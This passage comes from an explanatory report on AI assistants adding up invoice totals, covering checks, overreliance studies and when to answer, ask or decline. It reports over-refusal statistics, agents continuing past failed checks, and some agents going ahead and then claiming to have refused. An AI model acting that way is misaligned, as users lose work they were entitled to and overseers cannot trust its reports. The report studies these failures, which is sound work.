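6. Dates. Convert dates stored as text into real dates, and count the ones that fail. Look at the earliest and latest dates, and find out whether 03/04/2025 means 3 April or March 4.
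7. Blanks. Count the missing amounts. Spreadsheets usually ignore blank cells, so an "average of 226 invoices" may really be an average of 220. A blank can also mean that the amount was illegible, and treating it as zero would make the total too low.
8. Control totals. Compare the result with a figure from another source, such as the company's accounts or a supplier's yearly statement. If there is a single error, the difference is often a clue. A difference equal to one invoice suggests that it is missing or counted twice, and a difference of twice a credit note suggests a wrong sign. Swapping two neighbouring digits, such as 54 for 45, changes a whole-euro amount by a multiple of 9.
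9. A second method. Go back to the original documents, because another calculation from the same table will repeat its errors. Checking the ten largest invoices covers the mistakes that could change a sum the most. A random sample can reveal more widespread problems, and the 3/n rule for rejected files works here too: if 60 sampled rows are all correct, probably no more than about 5% of the table is wrong.

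The assistant can build most of these checks into the program and make it stop when one fails, which is safer than relying on an agent that may continue anyway. The assistant should compare the result with the control total after running the individual checks. In the five-row example, the difference of €2,545.90 doesn't match any single invoice or credit note because it combines three errors. If the assistant has already removed the duplicate and corrected the sign, the remaining difference is €4,095.90, which is the gap between €4.10 and €4,100. A matching control total is strong evidence but not proof, because errors in the calculations can cancel out and still give the right total.

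## Weighing what a wrong number does to the user's decision

Some errors will get past every check. Many are harmless because the user would have made the same decision with the right number. Others change the decision, and the harm then depends largely on whether anyone notices in time.

### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a department has a spending limit of €10 million a year. An assistant adds up its invoices and reports €9.4 million, so the manager thinks there is €600,000 left and approves another purchase. If the assistant missed 8% of the spending, the true total is €9.4 million ÷ 0.92, or about €10.2 million, and the department was already more than €200,000 over its limit before the manager approved the new purchase.

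To see how large a gap would matter, let R be the reported total, L the limit and m the share of spending that the total leaves out. The true total is R ÷ (1 − m), and it exceeds the limit when

m > 1 − R/L

For this department, the right-hand side is 1 − 9.4/10, or 6%. With a lower reported total, a gap of 8% would make no difference:

| Reported total | True total if 8% is missing | Largest gap that stays within the limit |
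|---|---|---|
| €5.0 million | €5.4 million | 50% |
| €8.0 million | €8.7 million | 20% |
| €9.0 million | €9.8 million | 10% |
| €9.4 million | €10.2 million | 6% |
| €9.9 million | €10.8 million | 1% |

These percentages refer to money, not files. The department's total is about €817,000 too low, and a single large invoice could account for the whole shortfall. An assistant could therefore read 239 of 240 files and still miss 8% of the spending.

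Errors become relatively larger when the user subtracts one total from another. If the department also earns €10.5 million, the reported spending leaves a surplus of €1.1 million, but the true surplus is only about €280,000. An 8% gap in the spending makes the surplus look almost four times as large as it is.

The direction of the error matters too. When the user has to stay below a limit, missing invoices are dangerous because they make the total look safe. Duplicates make the total too high, so the manager might put off a purchase that the department could afford. When the total has to reach a minimum, duplicates are the dangerous error. If a company needs €10 million in sales to qualify for a loan, counting a sale twice could lead it to apply when it doesn't qualify.

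A rough calculation can help the user decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the department is over its limit, and that exceeding it would cost the department €50,000. The expected loss is €2,500, which easily justifies spending an hour or two looking for missing invoices. If the reported total were €5 million, the chance would be close to zero and a rough figure would be enough.

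### Whether people notice a wrong answer

The manager might still notice that €9.4 million can't be right. But experiments suggest that people often accept an assistant's output when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Most of these experiments used puzzles or general questions instead of totals from files.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on seven short puzzles that tempt people to give a wrong number. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers secretly made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

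In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident.

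The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The next table gives the share of puzzles that people solved, including those on which they didn't consult the chatbot:

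| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped a good deal, but participants who received them still did much worse with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot regularly, the time limit lowered the share of correct answers from 20.4% to 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong. Someone who needs a total before a meeting may be in a similar position.

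*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people admitted that they didn't know, which Shaw and Nave didn't do. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, chosen because the chatbot nearly always got them wrong. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the chatbot.

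Three of the experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. In the first of these experiments, payment had little effect on how often people said it. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, so in the next one, with 843 people, they repeated the rule at every question:

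| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Chatbot, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No chatbot, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Chatbot, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the chatbot less often and got somewhat more answers right. But by these figures, those who had the chatbot still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those who didn't.

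The drop in correct answers is partly a result of the study's design, since a chatbot that is almost always wrong will mislead anyone who listens to it. Newer models often got most of the questions right when the researchers tried them. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is more relevant to totals. A manager with no total knows it is missing and may ask the accounts department for it, but one with a wrong total has no obvious reason to ask. People almost stopped saying they didn't know even in the last experiment, where the chatbot's answer appeared automatically.

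People can learn to distrust a bad assistant, but they seem to need someone to tell them when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, while one with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a chatbot that had been wrong every time was no less persuasive. In another experiment, participants trusted chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

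Someone who asks for a yearly total rarely finds out quickly if it is wrong. If the assistant skips four invoices, the error goes unnoticed until a supplier or an auditor catches it, perhaps months later. By then the user may have relied on the same assistant for dozens of other totals.

### How far this carries over to totals from files

In some ways, people may be more likely to accept a wrong total than a wrong answer to a puzzle. Anyone can check the price of the ball in a minute, but checking 240 invoices takes hours. However, many people would have thought of Shaw and Nave's wrong answers anyway, which makes those answers more tempting than a wrong total, unless the total happens to be what the user expected. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites earlier work in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that agreed with their own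 initial errors. A manager who believes the department is within its limit may therefore be the least likely to question €9.4 million.

Users also know things about their own files that no participant knew about the puzzles. The owner of a company that pays its landlord €200,000 a year would probably notice that a yearly total of €80,000 is impossible, but would be much less likely to notice a total that is 8% too low.

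The assistants in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a good assistant should be, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they didn't test one that is usually right. People might trust such an assistant more, and with better reason, which would make its occasional errors harder to catch. The payments were also small, and people whose jobs depend on a number may take more care than the participants did.

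*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of a user who receives a computed number. The researchers showed 90people whose work involves data analysis ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of which were wrong. In two of the wrong statements, the chatbot had supposedly calculated correctly but misreported the result. For example, one statement said the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844 times. The other two came from calculations that left out a filter, so that a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it adds up every invoice when the user asked only for those from 2025.

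Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The 30 people who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones 1.63 on average and the right ones 1.11. The difference may come from the particular statements, but these participants evidently couldn't tell which ones were wrong. Like a user who gets only a total, they had no data to check. Another 30 people, who also saw the program code, rated the wrong statements 0.03 on average, close to the midpoint.

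The figure of 2,000 is about 8% too high, so the error is proportionally as large as the gap in the department's spending. This error would hardly matter to anyone deciding which country to advertise in. Participants' ratings can't show whether they would have been more careful with a number that a decision depended on.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave people more help and more reason to be suspicious. Ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed eight data analyses by an AI model, each with a plain-language description of the method. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers could earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment. Even so, the group didn't consistently find any of the flaws. In one task, half of the participants missed that the model had tested only a price of $1,000 when it should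 have looked for the best price between $800 and $1,200.

The reviewers were better at spotting a mistake in front of them than at noticing that something was missing. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. Missing files may be hard to notice for the same reason, since nothing in the answer draws attention to them. The study was small, though, and its tasks mostly involved choosing a method, which is harder to judge than whether a total includes everything.

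### Wrong figures in real decisions

Well-documented cases of a wrong AI total clearly leading to a bad decision are hard to find. Their scarcity is a poor guide to how often this happens, because people can't report errors they never discovered. Surveys by companies that sell AI, or software for checking it, are weak evidence because they also miss undiscovered errors and the companies have a commercial interest in the results.

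In 2025, an engineer from the US government's cost-cutting team built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) reported that the tool assigned a value of $34 million to more than a thousand contracts, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A thousand contracts at $34 million each would come to $34 billion, so any total based on these values would have been useless. Sorting the contracts by value would have revealed the problem at once, because so many had the same amount.

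The tool had read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica separately analyzed the tool's instructions and found that it sometimes took an unrelated number from the page and sometimes used an outdated version of the contract. The correct amounts were available in public databases.

The department later cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the tool's list. The wrong amounts may not have affected those decisions. The tool selected contracts mostly by whether they directly supported patient care, and the engineer said that staff later corrected the amounts. The department also said that its employees review every contract several times before cancelling it. Such reviews are only useful if people have time for them, and one employee recalled having just a few hours to justify a contract in an earlier round, before the tool existed.

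In 2024, a New York court considered a disputed estimate of how much money a family trust had lost by keeping a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the proceeds. The expert witness who calculated the estimate had used a chatbot to cross-check calculations of this kind, according to the ABA Journal. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Microsoft Copilot what $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have become after 16 years, and it gave a different answer on each of three computers.

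The expert's figures also had more basic problems. Schopf (2024) explains in *Matter of Weber* that the calculation began more than three years too early, before the trust owned the property, and left out property taxes for 13 of the years. Recalculating the same numbers, with or without a chatbot, would not have revealed either mistake. The mistakes did no lasting harm because the other side challenged the figures in court and the judge went through them closely, but few totals from a pile of invoices are checked that carefully.

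### Compared with people working alone

People make many mistakes without AI, so it is fair to compare the assistant's answer with what the user would have done without it. People who took the tests by Li and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues did much better than the models but still got at least one question in six wrong, and a busy manager might do worse.

An unreliable assistant can even improve results overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet the people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for those who didn't. Let U be the share that people solve alone, A the share they solve when the assistant is right, and B the share when it is wrong. The assistant then helps on average if it is right more often than

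(U − B) ÷ (A − B)

In the first experiment, this comes to (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5), or 36%. With payment and feedback, it rises to 53%, because those participants did much better on their own and had more to lose from bad advice. If people always accepted the assistant's answer, A would be 100% and B zero, and the assistant would have to be right more often than they are. The formula assumes that people would use the assistant the same way however accurate it was. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't when one of them puts a department over its limit.

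People and programs also tend to make different kinds of mistakes. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) suggests that AI may reduce small slips such as typing errors but can repeat the same error throughout a spreadsheet. Someone typing 240 amounts might get two or three wrong, while a program that ignores minus signs will get every credit note wrong. Once someone finds the program's mistake, though, correcting one line fixes every credit note, whereas someone has to find each typing error separately.

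The study also warns that people who let AI build a spreadsheet may never understand how it works, and totals carry a similar risk. A person who adds up the invoices by hand will probably notice that the landlord's are the largest, or that there is none for August. Someone who receives only the total has seen none of this and can't easily judge whether the total is plausible.

Working through 240 invoices by hand takes four hours at a minute each, and many users would rather guess or go without. If the department has spent about €5 million of its €10 million budget, an approximate total in two minutes is more useful than an exact one this afternoon. If it has spent about €9.4 million, an exact total may be worth the four hours, but the manager would probably learn more from one hour spent on the largest invoices and on suppliers whose bills seem to be missing.

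## Deciding whether to answer, answer in part, ask or decline

Whether an assistant should give a total depends on how likely the total is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. A wrong total may be worse than none for a manager whose department is close to its spending limit.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and declining is worth 0. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, its answer is worth on average

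p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This equals p(1 + c) − c, so the assistant should answer when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

A model that reads each invoice with 99% accuracy has only about a 9% chance of reading all 240 correctly. It should then give an exact total only if a wrong total would do less than a tenth as much harm as a right one would do good, which is rarely true. A program that gives the right total nine times out of ten is worth using as long as a wrong total would do less than nine times as much harm as a right one would do good.

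The value of p also depends on what counts as a right answer. If the user needs the total only to the nearest €10,000, small misreadings no longer make the answer wrong, and p goes up. An assistant can judge both p and c better if it knows what the number is for.

Declining isn't always worth exactly 0. If its value is d, the assistant should answer when

p > (c + d) ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose a wrong answer is worth −3. If the accounts department can supply the right total by the afternoon, declining might be worth 0.8, because the user loses only a few hours. The assistant should then answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. If the user would otherwise make a wild guess, declining might be worth −0.6, and the threshold falls to 60%. The same formula works for any other reply, such as a subtotal, with d as the value of that reply.

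Nobody knows c exactly, and the assistant has to estimate p. The rule is still useful for comparing models, because it shows how harmful errors must be before a cautious model is the better choice.

### A bold model and a cautious one

OOLONG, the benchmark of counting and comparison questions, happens to provide such a comparison. On texts of 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. When they refused, the models described the task as impossible or intractable. As shares of all the questions, the results were:

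| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Wrong | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Declined | 17.0% | 68.0% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 20 more right answers than GPT-5.2 and 31 more wrong ones. GPT-5.2 is therefore the better model only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 20/31, or about 0.65, of the benefit from a right one. For most totals that people act on, the harm is probably greater than that.

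But if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.12, GPT-5.2's answers also do more harm than good, and a model that declined every question would beat both. GPT-5.2 is the best of the three only when the penalty is between 0.65 and 1.12. Someone preparing a tax return shouldn't rely on either model's reading of such a long text.

Bertsch and colleagues interpret the result the other way. They accept that some caution is appropriate on questions that are hard for models, but think GPT-5.2 would probably do better, perhaps much better, if it attempted more of them. That is true of its benchmark score, since OOLONG gives no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer, but whether it is true for a user depends on c.

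GPT-5.2 also doesn't seem to have chosen very well which questions to decline. It attempted fewer than half as many as GPT-5, yet its accuracy on those it attempted was only about 8 points higher. If it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, the gap should have been larger. This is only suggestive, because the two models might have done differently on the same questions. Debate about whether the task was impossible or intractable also appeared in 26.6% of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces that the researchers sampled.

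The questions in OOLONG had answers, but the answers were very hard to find by reading alone. GPT-5 scored much higher when a program could send the records to other agents, so an assistant that doubts its own reading should try a program before it declines.

### Stopping when a check fails

An assistant that checks its work also has to act on the result. If 30 of the 240 invoices are illegible, it shouldn't report a yearly total as if it had read them all. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop in situations like this. It contains 97 tasks based on 15 industrial quality-control cases, in which each stage of the analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, before engineers study why a product's measurements vary, they have to confirm that the measuring instrument isn't causing too much of the variation.

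The researchers paired tasks so that the agent faced the same decision with different data. In one version a check succeeded and the agent should have continued. In the other the check failed and the agent should have stopped or switched to a different analysis. Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of the cases where the check succeeded and 19% of those where it failed. No model chose correctly in more than 25% of the cases where the check failed.

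The agents often had the evidence they needed. In 272 of the decisions where they should have stopped or switched, the agent reported the check's result and the scoring program confirmed it. The agent still made the wrong decision in 201 of these, and in 174 of those 201 its own record listed the failed check before the analysis that the check ruled out. An assistant makes much the same mistake if it notes that 30 invoices are illegible, then adds up the rest and calls the result the yearly total.

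The strict scoring counted an error whenever an agent ran an invalid analysis, even if its report left out the result, so certified quality-control experts reviewed the reports for 60 of the decisions. By their judgment, agents were right in 75% of the cases where they should have continued and 50% of those where they should not, which narrowed the gap between the two rates from 73 points to 25. The experts' judgment is more relevant to someone who sees only the final reply, and by that measure the agents still did poorly. The experts estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where a check had failed, with a margin of error from 31% to 61%.

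Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. The effect varied widely:

| Model | Right when it should stop or switch | Right when it should continue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% → 25% | 78% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

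(The last column covers all 248 decisions to continue, including those without a matching task, so its figures are lower than the 92% above.)

GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked agent, improved most on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or switched, getting about 29 more right, but it got about 37 fewer right where it should have continued. By this count, the instruction is worthwhile only if carrying on after a failed check does at least 1.3 times as much harm as failing to continue after a successful one. That seems likely for a tax return, but perhaps not for a rough budget. Even with the instruction, the other 12 models got fewer than half of the stop-or-switch decisions right.

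On a smaller set of tasks, the researchers instead told two of the models which conditions each analysis required. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 44% of the stop-or-switch decisions right, up 25 points, and its accuracy when it should have continued stayed about the same. The same instruction lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy when it should have continued by 42 points. A company that gives its assistant a rule like this should therefore test it on files without problems as well as files with them.

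The wording of the rule may matter too. In 16 further tasks from the life sciences, three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 stop decisions correctly when their instructions set out the full protocol. When the instructions gave only the thresholds, and not the consequence of failing a check, correct stops on the first attempt fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. The numbers are small, but they suggest that "report any illegible invoices" is a weaker instruction than "if any invoice is illegible, do not call the result a total".

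### Noticing that something is wrong

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for everyday jobs such as managing files and booking travel. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task can go ahead, while the other contains a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two sources. The agent could pass the second task by refusing or asking for clarification. It had to pass both tasks to get credit for the pair, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

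Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not have. Being good at the first kind didn't make a model better at the second, and a model that completed one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to refrain from carrying out the other half.

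Models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of those pairs right. They were worst at noticing conflicting evidence, at 28%. In one task with conflicting evidence, the user asked for a briefing on a document that should have been the approved 2024 version. The file's properties said 2024, but the official registry listed 2025. Two copies of an invoice with different amounts present the same kind of problem. By these results, an assistant is more likely to mention a file it can't open than two files that contradict each other.

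When agents should have held back, they did so openly in 59.9% of cases and carried on in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user they were holding back or ask a question. In the remaining 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused. Where the problem came up only during the work, agents had seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that agents often carry on despite having the evidence.

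About half of the tasks only asked for information, as a question about a total does. Models held back correctly in 61.8% of these cases and in 58.5% of those that involved an action, such as deleting a file. They were hardly more careful when a mistake could do lasting damage, so they don't seem to take c into account much.

### Declining a question that has an answer

Declining to answer can also be a mistake. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them released in 2025, on 114 questions about short documents describing invented companies. Only 54 of the questions could be answered from the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at recognizing the unanswerable questions, with 95% right in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined 26% of the answerable ones on average, more than any other model. GPT-5 recognized nearly as many of the unanswerable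 questions, 90% and 93%, and declined only 6.5% of the answerable ones. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they show that a model can recognize most unanswerable questions without declining a quarter of the answerable ones.

Some refusals resulted from how the researchers prepared the documents. They cut large tables into pieces and shuffled them, as a retrieval system might, and nearly all the models then failed to find the right data. The models often declined to answer even though the pieces contained everything they needed. A user who gets a refusal about a large spreadsheet may therefore get an answer by asking the assistant to open the original file.

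Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, asked 51 questions about a 780-page report on the finances of an Indian state. A system that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the passages most similar to the question declined 11 questions that the report could answer, and also answered four of the five that it could not. When the model could search and read the report directly, it declined one answerable question but still answered two of the five unanswerable ones. Five questions are too few to show which system is better at declining when the report has no answer.

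In a pilot, the researchers asked for the difference between the state's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus. The two figures are only 47 lines apart in the report, but the search never returned both. The model replied that it couldn't find the deficit in the excerpts. That was the right reply given what it had seen, but a user could easily take it to mean that the figure wasn't in the report. An assistant should say that the files lack something only after it has looked through the files themselves.

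### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Most benchmarks give credit for right answers and none for anything else. This sets c at 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. On OOLONG-synth, for example, guessing would earn about 16%, while declining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that such grading is one reason models state false things confidently, because developers train and compare models using tests that reward a lucky guess over "I don't know". The paper proposes that tests state a penalty for wrong answers. A question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, since a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one. This is the rule above with c set at 3.

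Liu and colleagues also point out that a test that scores only completed tasks can't detect whether an agent stops when it should. In their results, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have made them look like a clear improvement.

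Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping could count as success and that invalid work would earn nothing, yet 12 of the 13 models still went wrong in most cases where a check had failed. They conclude that pressure to complete the task can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose argument is about how developers train and select models, because a sentence in the instructions may not undo a habit a model acquired in training.

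If the penalty for wrong answers is high enough, the best strategy is to decline every hard question, as the OOLONG figures show for any c above 1.12. Paired tests avoid this problem because an agent that always declines scores zero. No single penalty is right for all users, since a wrong total does much more harm in a tax return than in a rough budget. Announcing the penalty helps with this in a test, but users rarely say how much harm an error would do, so the assistant has to infer it or ask.

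### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives general principles for these decisions. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, the company explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the values behind the new version, three of which apply directly to totals:

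- Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.
- Care includes doing work that people can rely on.
- Human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed more concrete defaults. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes several, including asking clarifying questions when necessary, expressing uncertainty and using the right tool for the job. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

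Anthropic uses its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. The document describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. It warns against excessive caution and says that the risks of Claude being too unhelpful are "just as real to us" as the risks of it being harmful or dishonest. It also says that Claude should match its uncertainty to the evidence, in a passage that *Model Integrity and Character* quotes.

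Under Claude's constitution, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where its help falls short. It should not deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it doesn't have to explain why, but it must be open about not helping.

By this standard, a subtotal for 226 invoices is fine if the assistant calls it a subtotal. With invoices, the assistant also rarely has a good reason not to explain why it can't give a full total. If it says that four scans are illegible, the user can send better ones, which they wouldn't know to do if it said only that it couldn't help.

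Both companies agree that a model should admit its limits. Anthropic's text is more explicit about partial help and the harm of refusing too much, while OpenAI's value of human agency gives a model a reason to provide something the user can work with. None of these principles specifies how likely a total must be to be correct before the model states it, so that remains a matter of judgment. The principles also describe how the companies intend models to behave, and actual behavior can differ. In Peng and colleagues' tests without the extra instruction, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice after 23% of failed checks and Claude Fable 5.1 after 17%.

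### Giving a subtotal

Usually the assistant can offer something more useful than a refusal, such as a subtotal for the files it could read. This may settle the user's question. If a department has a limit of €10 million and the legible invoices come to €10.1 million, the department has exceeded its limit unless some of the illegible files are credit notes.

The assistant can also estimate how high the total could be. If the legible invoices add up to S, and each of the m missing invoices is for no more than a, then

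S ≤ total ≤ S + m × a

Suppose S is €9.2 million and four scans are illegible. If those scans come from suppliers that have never billed more than €50,000 at a time, the total is probably no higher than €9.4 million. The manager can then be fairly confident that the department is within its limit, but not that it can afford a €700,000 purchase.

An assistant that can offer a subtotal should also be more confident before it gives a full total. Suppose a correct total scores 1, a subtotal 0.6 and a wrong total −3. The assistant should then give a full total only if that total is more than (3 + 0.6)/4, or 90%, likely to be right. If it had no subtotal to offer, the threshold would be 75%.

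Leaving out the last step of a calculation can be better than guessing at it. If the assistant has no exchange rate, it can give one total in euros and another in dollars, which the user can convert in a minute. If it can't tell whether two invoices are duplicates, it can give the total with both and say how much lower it would be if only one counted. But if half of the invoices are missing, a subtotal may be too far from the real figure to be useful, and the assistant should ask for the rest first.

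### Asking a question first

An assistant can calculate perfectly and still give the wrong number because it misunderstood the question. Suppose it has a probability q of choosing the interpretation the user meant, and a probability r of calculating correctly once it has chosen. Without asking, it gives the right answer with probability q × r. If the user's reply removes all doubt, this rises to r. Each extra right answer gains 1 and avoids a loss of c, so asking is worth

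(1 + c) × r × (1 − q)

minus whatever the delay costs the user. If there is a 70% chance that the user wants value-added tax included, r is 95% and c is 3, asking is worth 4 × 0.95 × 0.3, or 1.14. That is more than the value of a right answer, so the assistant should certainly ask if it can give only one number. If it is 98% sure what the user wants, asking is worth just 0.08. Then it is better to answer and state the assumption.

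If a request can be read in two ways and the assistant can easily give both totals, it doesn't need to ask which one the user meant. Asking is most useful when the interpretations would require different work, or when there are too many interpretations to list. The assistant should ask only about choices that would noticeably change the result.

The system that Zhu and colleagues built checks for seven kinds of ambiguity before it searches, including vague adjectives and unclear grammar. In their examples, "How many high-impact NLP authors?" gives 11 authors by one common measure of influence and 43 by another. A question about conference papers "on climate change in Europe" gives 18 if "in Europe" describes the authors and 64 if it describes the climate change. The number of employees who "did not complete at least three" safety courses is 189 or 37, depending on what "not" applies to. Similarly,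 "invoices from German suppliers over €5,000" could mean single invoices above that amount, or all invoices from suppliers whose invoices total more than that.

The system first identifies the kind of ambiguity, then asks a question designed for it, and finally rewrites the user's request in unambiguous form. To test this on a collection of 492 ambiguous questions, Zhu and colleagues had a second model play the user, and people judged whether each rewritten question was correct:

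| Model | Rewriting directly | Identifying the ambiguity first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 77% |

Identifying the ambiguity first helped every model, but the best still got about one question in five wrong. These are older models, and current ones may do better. The models were better at spotting vague thresholds and dates, such as "large" or "recent", than ambiguous logic. Every question in the collection was ambiguous, so the test can't measure how often the system would ask users unnecessary questions. Real users are also more likely than simulated ones to misunderstand a clarifying question or answer it without thinking.

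It therefore makes sense for the assistant to repeat its interpretation with the result, even after the user has answered its question. A line such as "Total of invoices dated in 2025, including tax, minus credit notes" lets the user see at once if the interpretation is wrong.

### Handing over a program

The assistant can write a program for the user to run when code execution is off, when the collection is too large to upload, or when the user isn't allowed to share the files. This is often more useful than an estimate, because the program runs on the user's computer and can open every file in the collection.

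The program may run but give the wrong total. The assistant can't test it on files it hasn't seen, and Necula's experiment with official statistics found that such programs are often wrong when the model doesn't know what the data's categories mean. The assistant should therefore ask for the column names and a few sample rows, with invented names and amounts if the data is confidential. It should also tell the user that the program is untested. A good first test is to run it on five invoices and compare the result with a total worked out by hand.

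The program should run the checks itself and make failures hard to overlook. If it couldn't read some files, it could list them and print "Subtotal" instead of "Total". A fixed rule in a program will do this every time, whereas the agents in Peng and colleagues' tests often noted a failed check and carried on.

### When to decline

The assistant should decline to give a figure when neither a partial figure nor a question to the user would help. If the user asks what the company spent in 2025 and all the files are quotations, the assistant can't give a total, because a quotation doesn't show that the company bought anything. The assistant should also withhold a total that differs widely from the company's accounts if it can't explain why and the user needs an exact figure. It can still report how large the difference is and what it has ruled out, so that the user or an accountant can continue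 the work.

A refusal is most useful when the assistant declines only what it can't do and says what it would need in order to help. For the quotations, it might reply: "These 240 files are quotations, so they don't show what you actually spent. If you send the invoices or a bank export for 2025, I can work out the total."

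## Saying how sure the answer is

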